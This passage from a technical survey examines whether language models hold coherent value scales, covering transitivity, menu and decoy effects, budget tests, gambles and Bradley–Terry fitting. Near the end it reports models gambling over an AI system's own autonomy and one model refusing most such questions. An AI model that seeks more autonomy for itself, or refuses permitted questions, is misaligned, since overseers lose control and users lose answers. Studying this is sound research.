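| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (OpenAI) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 60.0 | – |
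| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | 58.2 | – |
| Mistral Small (Mistral) | – | 59.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Base (Z.ai) | 10.1 | – |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more coherent and that size does not. Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 33, 20 and 17 points. It added only four points for Opus 4.6 and two for Nemotron, and it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by nine, so the evidence for a benefit comes mostly from one model family. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues, which also found that models complied better with the axioms of choice when they used more reasoning tokens, though violations were widespread. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

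#### Noise, flat curves and the base model

With 20 trials per tier, sampling noise could cause many of the failures. If a model's true choice probabilities for two neighboring tiers are 0.50 and 0.60, then with independent trials the better tier will be chosen less often about one time in five. A curve has six such steps, so even a perfectly consistent model whose true probabilities rose evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 would pass at most about a quarter of the time.

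The calculation doesn't apply directly, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the trials at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer. The ten trials in each order therefore give little more information than one trial, and most choice probabilities will be near 0, 0.5 or 1. Ajayi and colleagues do report that the models committed decisively, with probabilities near 0 or 1.

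Temperature 0 removes most of the sampling noise, but it magnifies small differences. A change in phrasing that moves the log-odds in favor of a tier from 0.1 to −0.1 flips the recorded answer. A model with a shared scale and a slight sensitivity to wording would therefore fail whenever a ladder came close to the value of the alternative. The paper's headline figure does not account for this sensitivity or for sampling noise. An appendix defines several checks, including a count of statistically significant reversals and a bootstrap that redraws the trials, but the paper reports no results from them. The bootstrap would have detected little here, because redrawing answers from an observed rate of 0 or 1 returns the same curve every time.

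A curve also counts as coherent if it stays flat at 0 because an alternative beats all seven tiers every time, though such a curve doesn't show whether the model registers the tiers. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but the paper describes its average curves as notably flat, and it has the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, 58% with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning shows such a trend in 86% of its curves, yet only 25% of them never fall. The score therefore rewards a model partly for ignoring the differences between tiers.

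Flat curves may also explain some of the variation by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about lives and species passed, against 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. The paper suggests that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but a ladder about saving lives could also win nearly every comparison at every tier, which would produce a flat curve. The samples are also tiny, with one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom, and four for lives and species.

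The most striking number in the table is the 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, the model before any training as an assistant. MINT reads it as support for the idea that such models contain many possible personas, among which later training selects. But the researchers scored this model from its token probabilities instead of sampled answers. If they used the raw probabilities, two tiers would almost never tie exactly, and a drop from 0.500 to 0.499 would fail a curve that would have passed for any other model in the table. The base model's curves do rise overall, with a significant trend in 87% of them. The 2025 study of Llama models found the opposite pattern, with violations only in the chat-tuned versions.

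The ladder study shows that models often fail to extend a preference to a slightly better version of an option, even though they recognize the better version when they see the two side by side. It doesn't establish how many of these failures are cycles, or how many would remain if small effects of wording averaged out.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong was a one-sentence scene, such as a boy throwing rocks at grazing cows, that violated one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers compared all 21 pairs of principles in each of six sets of scenes, which ranged from severe to mild, and showed each pair in both orders. This gives 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all.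 The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning.

They read each choice probability from the model's distribution over its first token, so no sampling noise enters. They then checked each set of 21 probabilities against three models that differ in how much error they allow:

- The weak utility model requires one ordering that the model follows at least half the time on every pair, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
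- The high certainty model requires one ordering that the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- The general random utility model allows any mixture of orderings. Thirteen sets passed.

For five or fewer options, the triangle inequalities are enough to identify a mixture. Seven options need further constraints, so the researchers listed all 5,040 possible orderings and used a linear program to search for weights on them that reproduced the 21 probabilities.

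Sixty percent is far above chance, because only 0.24% of the possible ways to answer 21 pairs fit an ordering. But a single cycle is enough for a set to fail. The paper lists 39 cycles in the 24 sets that failed the weak model, which is 1.9% of the 2,100 triads. A random sample of these triads would have made the choices look almost perfectly transitive, even though no ordering could represent the choices in 40% of the sets.

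Changing which scene came first had a large effect. The two presentation orders gave different results in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, including eight where one order gave a ranking and the other a cycle. In Grok's fourth set, the violation of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second mildest.

Position bias can produce cycles on its own. Suppose a model has a perfect scale on which z beats y by 2 and y beats x by 2, plus a bias of 3 toward the first option, all in log-odds. If the researcher always shows x before y, x before z, and y before z, the log-odds are −2 + 3 = 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z, and −4 + 3 = −1 for x over z. The model then picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each 73% of the time. Swapping the options removes the cycle. Since Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, some of their 24 failures may reflect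 this bias in a model that does have a scale. Position bias can also make choices look transitive. A model that always picked the first option would show a perfectly transitive ranking if the researcher showed the principles in a fixed sequence, and the opposite ranking when the order was swapped.

Averaging is the usual remedy, but it can hide inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 probabilities for each pair, across both orders and all six severity levels. Four of the five language models then satisfied both the weak and the mixture models, with physical care always first and loyalty always last. But for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Gemini's averaged choices fit a mixture of orderings, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

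Averaging can also create a cycle. For example, values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for the choice probabilities p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(x,z) fit one ordering, and values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit another, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. This can't happen with the mixture model, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging can only help a model pass the mixture test.

Pooling the two presentation orders removes much of the position bias, since the model judges the same pair of scenes both times. The six severity levels involve different scenes, though, and a model could reasonably find one act of disloyalty worse than another. Because the researchers pooled everything at once, their results don't show how many of the 30 combinations would have an ordering if only the two presentation orders were combined. They published all 60 sets of probabilities, so others could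 check.

### Choosing triads that could fail

The most useful triads are those for which a rival explanation predicts a cycle. To test for local heuristics, a researcher can take options from three categories, such as money, labor and trees, and set the amounts close to the crossing points, where separate rules for each pair of categories are most likely to conflict. To test for rules that ignore small differences, a researcher can follow Tversky and build a series in which each step looks negligible but the ends differ clearly. Ladders like MINT's are useful when the fixed alternative falls in the middle, since an alternative that beats or loses to every tier can't be part of a cycle.

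A transitivity check needs the model's own answers, not pseudolabels, for all three pairs in both presentation orders. This includes the pair with the widest gap, which adaptive sampling tends to skip.

Noise is the harder problem, and it is worst for the closely matched options that make a test demanding. Suppose a researcher examines 10,000 triads in which the model is indifferent among all three options, and collects 20 independent answers per pair. If a simple majority decides each pair, about 1,400 triads will show a cycle. If a pair counts only when one option wins at least 15 of the 20 answers, the expected number of false cycles drops to about 0.2.

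The stricter rule misses real cycles. If each preference in a loop holds with probability 0.8, all three pairs reach 15 wins only about half the time. If each holds with probability 0.6, this happens about once in 500 attempts, and a researcher would need roughly 240 answers per pair for a good chance of confirming the loop. Researchers can avoid sampling so many answers when a model exposes its token probabilities.

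A researcher could test whether a set of triads is sensitive enough by planting a cycle. They could instruct a model to always choose an hour of work over a saved life, leave its other choices alone, and count the cycles again. If the rate of cycles hardly changes, a low rate in the original model is little evidence against rules of that kind.

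## Checking consistency across menus and lotteries

If a model has a shared value scale, the same scores should determine which of twenty options it picks, how it divides a budget and which of two gambles it takes. Pairwise tests can't check any of this. A model could compare two options attribute by attribute, as in Piantadosi and Hayden's construction, and use a quite different procedure for a longer list.

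### What a scale implies for larger menus

If a model picks an option from a large menu, it should also pick that option from any smaller menu that contains it. Economists call this contraction consistency, or Sen's condition α. Suppose a model picks $500 from a menu of $500, a kayak and an hour of work, but picks the kayak once a researcher removes the hour of work. This breaks the condition, because if $500 has a higher value than both other options, it has a higher value than the kayak. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives α from value maximization in this way. Choices satisfy both α and a companion condition about ties exactly when some value function produces them.

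Choices from pairs alone cannot violate contraction consistency, because the only smaller menus contain a single option. If those choices form a cycle, offering all three options together guarantees a violation, because each option loses to another in a pair. But the condition can also fail without a cycle. The model above might prefer the kayak to the money, the money to the work and the kayak to the work, which is transitive, and still pick the money from the full menu.

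*Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) describes one way this could happen. One agent handles small menus and another handles large ones, each with its own ordering. As options leave the menu, consistency breaks at most once, when the small-menu agent takes over. A language model might likewise answer two-option questions differently from long lists. Utilities fitted to its pairwise choices would then describe only its choices from small menus.

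Regularity extends the idea to choice probabilities. It requires that adding an option to a menu never raise the probability of choosing any option already there. Suppose a model picks the kayak over $500 in 40% of trials. If adding a second kayak with a cracked hull raises the first kayak's share to 50%, the choices violate regularity.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is stricter than regularity because it requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. If the money beats the kayak by 60% to 40%, the odds are 3 to 2. When a third option takes 25% of the choices, the money should keep 45% and the kayak 30%. Shares of 50% for the money, 25% for the kayak and 25% for the third option would satisfy regularity, since neither original option gained, but they would violate independence, since the odds are now 2 to 1.

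### Near-duplicate options

A failure of independence does not refute a single scale. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells a counterexample from Gérard Debreu. Suppose a listener picks a recording of another composer over either of two Beethoven recordings 60% of the time, and has no preference between the two Beethovens. Independence then requires odds of 3 to 2 to 2 when all three are on offer, so the other composer's share has to drop from 60% to 43% merely because a second Beethoven recording is available.

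More naturally, the other composer keeps 60% and the two Beethoven recordings get 20% each. The odds against either Beethoven recording double, from 3:2 to 3:1. A listener with one scale could easily choose this way. If the listener's score for Beethoven varies with mood, it rises and falls together for both recordings, so adding the second changes almost nothing about how often the listener picks Beethoven. Regularity holds, since each Beethoven recording's share fell from 40% to 20%.

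Even noise that is unrelated across options breaks independence, unless it has the distribution that gives the Bradley–Terry model. For example, three options might have normally distributed scores with equal variances, as in a Thurstonian model. If x averages one standard deviation above y and z, it beats y in 76% of pairwise trials, or odds of 3.2 to 1. When z is added to the menu, x wins 63% of the time and y 18%, so the odds of x over y rise to 3.5 to 1.

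A random utility model, which picks the option with the highest randomly drawn score, can't violate regularity if the menu doesn't change the distribution of the draws. The reason is the same as for a mixture of fixed orderings. A violation therefore rules out every such model, but it is still compatible with scores that depend on the other options present, such as scores that a system computes during the choice.

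### Decoys

Psychologists and marketing researchers use decoys to look for regularity violations. Suppose a model can choose between a job that pays $120 for two hours and one that pays $100 for one hour. A decoy that pays $110 for two and a half hours is worse than the $120 job on both pay and time, but it pays more than the $100 job. The attraction effect occurs if adding this decoy makes the model choose the $120 job more often. In the compromise effect, the model chooses an original option more often because the added option makes it look like the middle choice.

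A chooser that ranks the jobs on each attribute and adds up the ranks shows the attraction effect without any noise. When only the two jobs are offered, each wins on one attribute, so they tie. With the decoy added, the $120 job gets three points because it beats two jobs on pay and one on hours. The $100 job gets two points because it beats none on pay and two on hours. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) uses such changes in rank to explain the attraction effect with a fixed set of attributes. The chooser computes a single total for each job, but the total depends on the menu, so the job has no fixed score.

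Studies often report a weaker result than a regularity violation. If adding a third job cuts the $120 job's share from 40% to 38% and the $100 job's from 60% to 52%, the odds of choosing the $120 job over the $100 job have risen, but neither job has gained share. A researcher needs almost 400 independent answers per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 50%.

The evidence on decoys in language models is thin. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites Itzhak and colleagues, who found the attraction effect in models trained to follow instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) covers fast decision models, which score each listed option without generating text. It cites Rajput and colleagues, who found that a decoy shifts the scores of existing options by 3–12%. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*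 (2026) is a pre-registered test of one such model, Jev, which reports probabilities rounded to 0.01. This rounding can distort the odds between unlikely options. For example, true probabilities of 0.034 and 0.026 both round to 0.03, which turns odds of 1.3 to 1 into a tie.

Another problem is that models have probably read about the standard decoy experiments. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore tests the attraction and compromise effects with newly written product examples. But its models imitate particular people, so a decoy effect could be an accurate prediction of a person's choice rather than a feature of the model's own scoring.

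Shopping experiments offer indirect evidence about menus. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found that, in 14 of them, a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. Price mattered somewhat less when ratings differed, which the paper presents as evidence of hierarchical rules, with ratings first and price second. An additive scale would produce the same pattern. If a lower price adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing a product, it raises the probability from 50% to 73% when ratings are equal, but only from 95% to 98% when a better rating has already added 3. Separating the two explanations requires comparing effects in log-odds.

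### Adding a portfolio that nobody should want

The most detailed menu test of language models is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026 on investment portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Within one prompt, the odds between two letters depend only on their two logits, because the model uses softmax to turn logits into probabilities. But the model computes new logits for every prompt, so the odds between the same two portfolios could change with the menu, and testing is needed to find out whether they do.

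The completeness index, the probability of a permitted letter, measures only whether a model follows the answer format, so a model that flipped a coin between A and B would get a perfect score. The transitivity index is the share of triads in which the third answer agrees with the first two, counting only triads whose first two answers point the same way. Coin flips would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.95, but the paper's table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, which contradicts the minimum of 0.957 given in the text. In a third of the pairs in these triads, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other. The open-weight models got all of those pairs right, so easy comparisons account for part of the high scores.

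To test independence, Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. It is not a decoy in the usual sense, because both originals beat it. If D is the change in the log-odds between the original two, the index is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

An index of 1 means the odds did not change, and an index of 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third.

| Model | Transitivity index | Independence index | Implied change in odds (factor) | Equivalent change in return (percentage points) |
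|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
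| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages. The factor comes from inverting the index, which tends to understate the average shift. The final column is the shift in log-odds divided by the model's fitted sensitivity to return (how much one extra percentage point of expected return adds to the log-odds).

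Converting the shifts in odds to points of annual return changes which models look worst. Llama 3.1 8B has the best independence index, but its answers barely respond to return, so a small shift in its odds is equivalent to about four points of return. Gemma 4 has the worst index, largely because its answers are so decisive. For ten of the twelve models, the useless portfolio shifts the comparison as much as a change of 2 to 5 points in annual return would. Sampling noise explains some of this shift for the Claude and GPT models, which gave a limited number of answers per menu, but not for the open-weight models, whose probabilities are exact.

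These failures are more serious than Debreu's. His near-duplicate takes a large share from the option it resembles, so the odds can change without any option gaining share. A portfolio that is almost never chosen takes almost no share, so if the odds between the other two change, one of them must gain share. Suppose two portfolios are evenly matched and adding a third multiplies the odds between them by 15, as the average index for Gemma 4 implies. Regularity would then hold only if the third portfolio took at least 47% of the choices. That is very unlikely, because the open-weight models favored a portfolio by hundreds to one when it beat another on both return and risk. Buchanan and Foster report odds, not shares, so this is an inference, but it counts against every random utility model in which the menu does not change the scores.

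The layout of the question may cause this failure more than the value of the portfolios does. Models with strong position bias generally had the lowest independence scores, and adding a third option changes the positions of the others. The failure also persisted when Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt. Gemma 4 scored between 0.12 and 0.28 with all three wordings.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a known utility function, which gives each portfolio its expected return minus a penalty for risk. When trained only on pairs, the model matched the target log-odds almost exactly (R² of 0.998) and 99.9% of its scored triads were transitive, but its independence index was 0.587. A second model, trained the same way on a nearly risk-neutral target, had no intransitive triads but an index of 0.355. Adding a penalty for changes in the odds on three-option menus raised the indices to 0.800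 and 0.948. A model can therefore learn an almost perfect scale for pairs without applying it to triples, although training can teach it to do both.

### Budgets

In a budget test, a model divides a fixed sum between two goods at different prices, over many rounds. Economists check whether any utility function fits all the choices. By Afriat's theorem, one does if and only if the choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

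Suppose a model has 100 points to spend on dollars in two accounts in each of two rounds. In round one, a dollar costs 1 point in account A and 2 points in account B, and the model buys $20 in A and $40 in B. In round two the prices swap, and it buys $40 in A and $20 in B. In round one it could have bought the second bundle for 80 points, so it revealed a preference for the first bundle. In round two it could have bought the first bundle for 80 points, so it revealed a preference for the second. No utility function that increases with money fits both choices.

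As *Revealed Rationality* explains, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how bad such violations are. It is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions vanish when the chosen bundle counts as preferred only to bundles that cost at most e times the money spent. In this example the CCEI is 0.8, so the model wasted about 20% of its budget. Perfectly consistent choices score 1, but choices that violate GARP can also score 1 if a bundle lies exactly on the budget line.

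Chen and colleagues gave budget tasks to GPT in 2023. Mazeika and colleagues cite that study and STEER, a 2024 benchmark by Raman and colleagues, as evidence that models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks. They object, however, that the choices were too narrow to reveal a general value system. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the tasks with four models. Each model split 100 points between two accounts, one of which paid out at random, for 25 rounds with varying exchange rates. In a second version, it split the points between itself and another agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that the results depend on the prompt, the model and its version.

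A high CCEI can also come from a rule that involves no valuation. A model that puts 50 points in each account every time, without reading the exchange rates, scores a perfect 1, because that split always maximizes one utility function, the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. A model that puts everything in the cheaper account also scores 1. Researchers can rule out such rules by checking whether the split responds to prices, but both accounts hold the same good, so even a responsive model shows only how it divides money between two accounts. A budget test of a shared scale would have to mix kinds of good, such as meals for strangers and hours of the model's own work.

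### Gambles

Gambles can be used to measure how far apart a model's utilities are, which choices between sure outcomes leave undetermined. If a model is indifferent between receiving $500 and a coin flip between a kayak and an hour of work, then $500 lies halfway between the kayak and the hour of work on its utility scale. This follows from the expected utility property, under which the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

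Mazeika and colleagues tested this by treating gambles as additional options. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and $0 has a utility of −0.4, an even gamble between them should have a utility of 0.4. The average error fell as models scored higher on MMLU. This was also true of implicit gambles, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the model has to estimate each candidate's chances itself. The correlation between MMLU score and error for these gambles was −0.68.

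The result depends on which gambles are tested, because a model that ignored the probabilities and placed every gamble midway between its outcomes would fail only on uneven gambles. The comparison also assumes normal noise, and that assumption determines the spacing of the fitted utilities. A more direct check, which needs no fitted utilities, is whether a model that prefers x to y also prefers a coin flip between x and z to a coin flip between y and z, for any z.

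Portfolios are also gambles, and Buchanan and Foster fitted a quadratic expected-utility function to their models' choices between them. All twelve models were risk averse. For the open-weight models, the function explained 89% to 98% of the variance in log-odds between portfolios when an algorithm selected pairs with large, varied differences in return and risk. On pairs drawn at random from the same grid, it explained only 48% to 71%, although the estimated risk aversion hardly changed. The function therefore captures the broad tradeoff between risk and return but misses much of the detail in ordinary comparisons.

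If a model gives each outcome a fixed score, it should also make the same choice whether a researcher describes a gamble in terms of gains or losses. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families, with 20 trials per prompt, and found that framing effects were widespread but varied greatly between families.

### When consistency comes from arithmetic

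*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured models' risk attitudes by offering them a sure amount or an even gamble, and finding how large the sure amount had to be before a model chose it over the gamble. In the simplest task, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that always takes the higher expected value switches between 9 and 10, which the benchmark records as about 9.5. The switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

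Newer models were also steadier when the prompt changed. The researchers reworded the prompt in 37 ways, appended 31 kinds of irrelevant or unsurprising information, and changed the order and format of the options. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved, but Claude Opus 5's moved by up to 1.5 tokens.

The same trend appeared in a set of 21 conditions that included crop choices, hospital decisions and the model's own computing resources. Compared with bare numbers, the scenario shifted the switching point in 13 conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for GPT-4o. For their successors, it shifted the switching point in only one condition, a pension fund's investment decision.

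Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the improvement to models following expected value more often. Older models could calculate it too, but they more often chose based on the story instead. Two other language models read 13,538 answers that went against expected value, and most of the tested models, old and new, had stated the expected value in at least 93% of theirs. Among GPT answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice, but here the reasoning agrees with the choices.

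This kind of consistency is weak evidence for a stored scale. In one scenario, an AI system can have either a guaranteed 34 independent decisions per 100 or an even chance of 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averages 45 and chose it. They would have done the same if the numbers had counted bushels or bus trips, because the prompt supplied every value in the calculation and the models added only the assumption that more is better. Such a model would choose consistently across hundreds of gambles, but its answers would not show how it trades autonomy against crops.

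Opus 5 turned down the autonomy gamble even when the guaranteed number was only 14, explaining that it did not regard its own independence as something to maximize. The benchmark counts this answer as sensitivity to context, and it makes the model harder to predict from bare gambles. But it is the only one of these answers that depends on what the option is. The refusal could come from a scale on which autonomy scores low, or from a trained rule about accepting oversight.

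Models also gave steady answers when they followed fixed rules other than expected value. When a bad outcome would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, models avoided the gamble, and rewording the prompt moved the switching point by at most 0.06 (as a share of the gamble's range). When the low outcome was only a smaller quantity and the models were risk averse without a stated reason, rewording moved the switching point by 0.15 to 0.24. Stable answers under rewording therefore indicate that a model uses one procedure for that question, and that procedure can be a local heuristic.

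The models did not always maximize expected value in gambles over money. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid a gamble worth $10 million. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the discount rose from about 5% to 15%. This isn't incoherent, because a single utility function that curves more at large amounts would produce the same pattern, and a logarithmic one implies a discount of 13% for these gambles. The researchers did not try to establish whether the models have coherent utilities, and they left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the analysis because it refused too often. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

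A better test would use outcomes without numerical values. A researcher could ask a model to choose between a kayak for certain and a gamble that either saves a stranger's life or provides an hour of volunteer work at a food bank, and vary only the odds of the gamble. The model would then have to supply the values itself. If the probability at which it switches places the kayak's value between those of the other two outcomes, that value should also predict when it switches if the kayak appears in gambles with other outcomes. Reasoning could still confound the test, since a model could assign values on the spot and then calculate, and developers of several frontier models don't allow users to turn reasoning off.

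## Fitting a Thurstonian or Bradley–Terry model

How often a language model picks one option over another also indicates how far apart the two are in value. If it picks $500 over a kayak in 55% of trials and over an hour of work in 95%, the kayak is presumably closer in value to the $500. Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models use these frequencies to give every option a score. Both assume that scores vary from trial to trial and that the language model picks the option with the higher score, but they assume different noise distributions. If either fits well, a few hundred scores can reproduce tens of thousands of choice probabilities.

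### Two models of a noisy score

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. People don't always judge the same two drawings the same way, and he based his measurements on this inconsistency. In his account, each drawing produces a reaction that varies around a typical value, and the observer prefers whichever drawing produces the stronger reaction on that occasion.

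For two options x and y, let the scores on one trial be independent draws from normal distributions with means μ(x) and μ(y) and standard deviations σ(x) and σ(y). The model picks x if its score is higher. The difference between the scores is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y), so

p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Mazeika and colleagues fit this version, with a mean and a variance for each option. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every standard deviation at 1, which Thurstone called Case V and recommended only for rough measurement.

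If each option has its own variance, equal choice probabilities can correspond to unequal distances. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which each option's standard deviation is 1.5 times that of the option below it. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. An observer would pick B over A 71% of the time and C over B equally often, although the gap between B and C is 1.5 times as wide as the gap between A and B.

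Thurstone's full equation also has a term for correlation between the two scores, since a judge in a generous mood might rate both handwriting samples higher than usual. If two options with standard deviations of 1 differ by 1, the better one is chosen 76% of the time when the scores are independent, but 92% when they correlate at 0.75. Allowing a different correlation for every pair would add an unknown for every observed choice probability, so the model would have no unique solution. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the scores are independent.

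*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the second model to Zermelo in 1928 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength π and sets

p(x,y) = π(x) / (π(x) + π(y)).

With s = ln π, the log-odds of choosing x over y are s(x) − s(y).

In 1967, Thompson and Singh showed that this formula also follows from noisy scores. Let an option's score on one trial be s plus a random error, where the probability that the error falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). This is an extreme-value distribution. For x to win, its score must take some value u and y's score must fall below u. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second and integrating over u gives

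p(x,y) = ∫ e^(s(x) − u) exp(−e^(−u) (e^(s(x)) + e^(s(y)))) du = e^(s(x)) / (e^(s(x)) + e^(s(y))).

*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models as the logistic and probit cases of one family. It is hard to tell from data which of the two fits better. If x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that x will beat z 98.8% of the time, and a Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts 99.5%. That is a difference between about 12 and 5 losses for x in 1,000 trials, and detecting it takes far more than the usual 20 trials per pair.

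### Estimating the scores

Both fits look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If w(x,y) is the number of trials in which the language model picked x over y, the log-likelihood is

Σ [ w(x,y) ln p(x,y) + w(y,x) ln p(y,x) ],

summed over the pairs that the researcher compared. For Bradley–Terry, the maximum has a simple property. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain, each option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. A procedure that Ford published in 1957 uses this property:

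1. Give every option a strength of 1.
2. For each option x, add up n(x,y) / (π(x) + π(y)) over its opponents, where n(x,y) is the number of trials between them.
3. Divide x's total wins by this sum to get its new strength.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ratios between the strengths stop changing.

Suppose a researcher compares A, B and C 100 times per pair. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times and A beats C 60 times, so A has 133 wins, B has 100 and C has 67. All strengths start at 1, so in the first round each item's sum is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100. Dividing wins by this sum gives strengths of 1.33, 1.00 and 0.67. The second round gives 1.43, 0.97 and 0.61. The strengths settle at a ratio of about 1.59 to 1 to 0.63, whose natural logs give scores of 0.46, 0 and −0.46.

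Jee and Shaw (2026) used a version of this procedure in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* to score 200 films from 20,000 choices by each of eight language models. Thurstonian models have no equally simple update, so an optimizer adjusts the means and variances until the fit stops improving.

The same fit can estimate position bias. Butler and Whelan describe an extension by Davidson and Beaver that multiplies the strength of whichever option comes first by a constant. The log of this constant is the position bias b described earlier, and estimating it avoids the distortion in pooled counts. This extension assumes that b is the same for every option. A second extension gives each option separate strengths for the first and second positions.

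Fitting the model also requires a rule for answers that choose neither option. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, count each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option, so a language model that refused to compare two options would look the same as one that was indifferent between them.

### The zero point, the unit and the links between options

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them, and the choices can't determine where zero lies. Researchers have to set it by convention. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, make the utilities in each fit average zero. A negative utility in their results therefore means that an option scored below the average of its list, not that the language model would rather the outcome didn't happen.

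The unit is also a convention, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation in a Thurstonian model leaves all its probabilities unchanged. Thurstone used one option's scale value as the zero point and its standard deviation as the unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns for n options. He needed at least four options to solve the equations, but four options give six pairs for six unknowns, so no pairs are left to test the model. Bradley–Terry has only n − 1 unknowns because its noise has a fixed size, so three options leave one pair as a check.

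Scores for two groups of options can't be compared unless some comparisons link the groups. Suppose a researcher compares 250 sums of money with one another and 250 animals with one another, but never a sum with an animal. Adding any constant to all the animals' scores would fit the choices equally well, so the fit couldn't show whether a dog ranks above or below $500. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) therefore assumes that a chain of comparisons links every option to every other. A single comparison between the two groups would complete the chain, but the position of every animal relative to every sum would then depend on that one pair.

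A language model can thus seem to have one scale across two kinds of option because the fit assumes it. If lives and hours of work are each compared with money but never with each other, the fit still gives a distance between a life and an hour by adding the distance from life to money to the distance from money to hour. Only a direct comparison of lives with hours can show whether the language model's choices agree with that distance.

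### Unanimous choices

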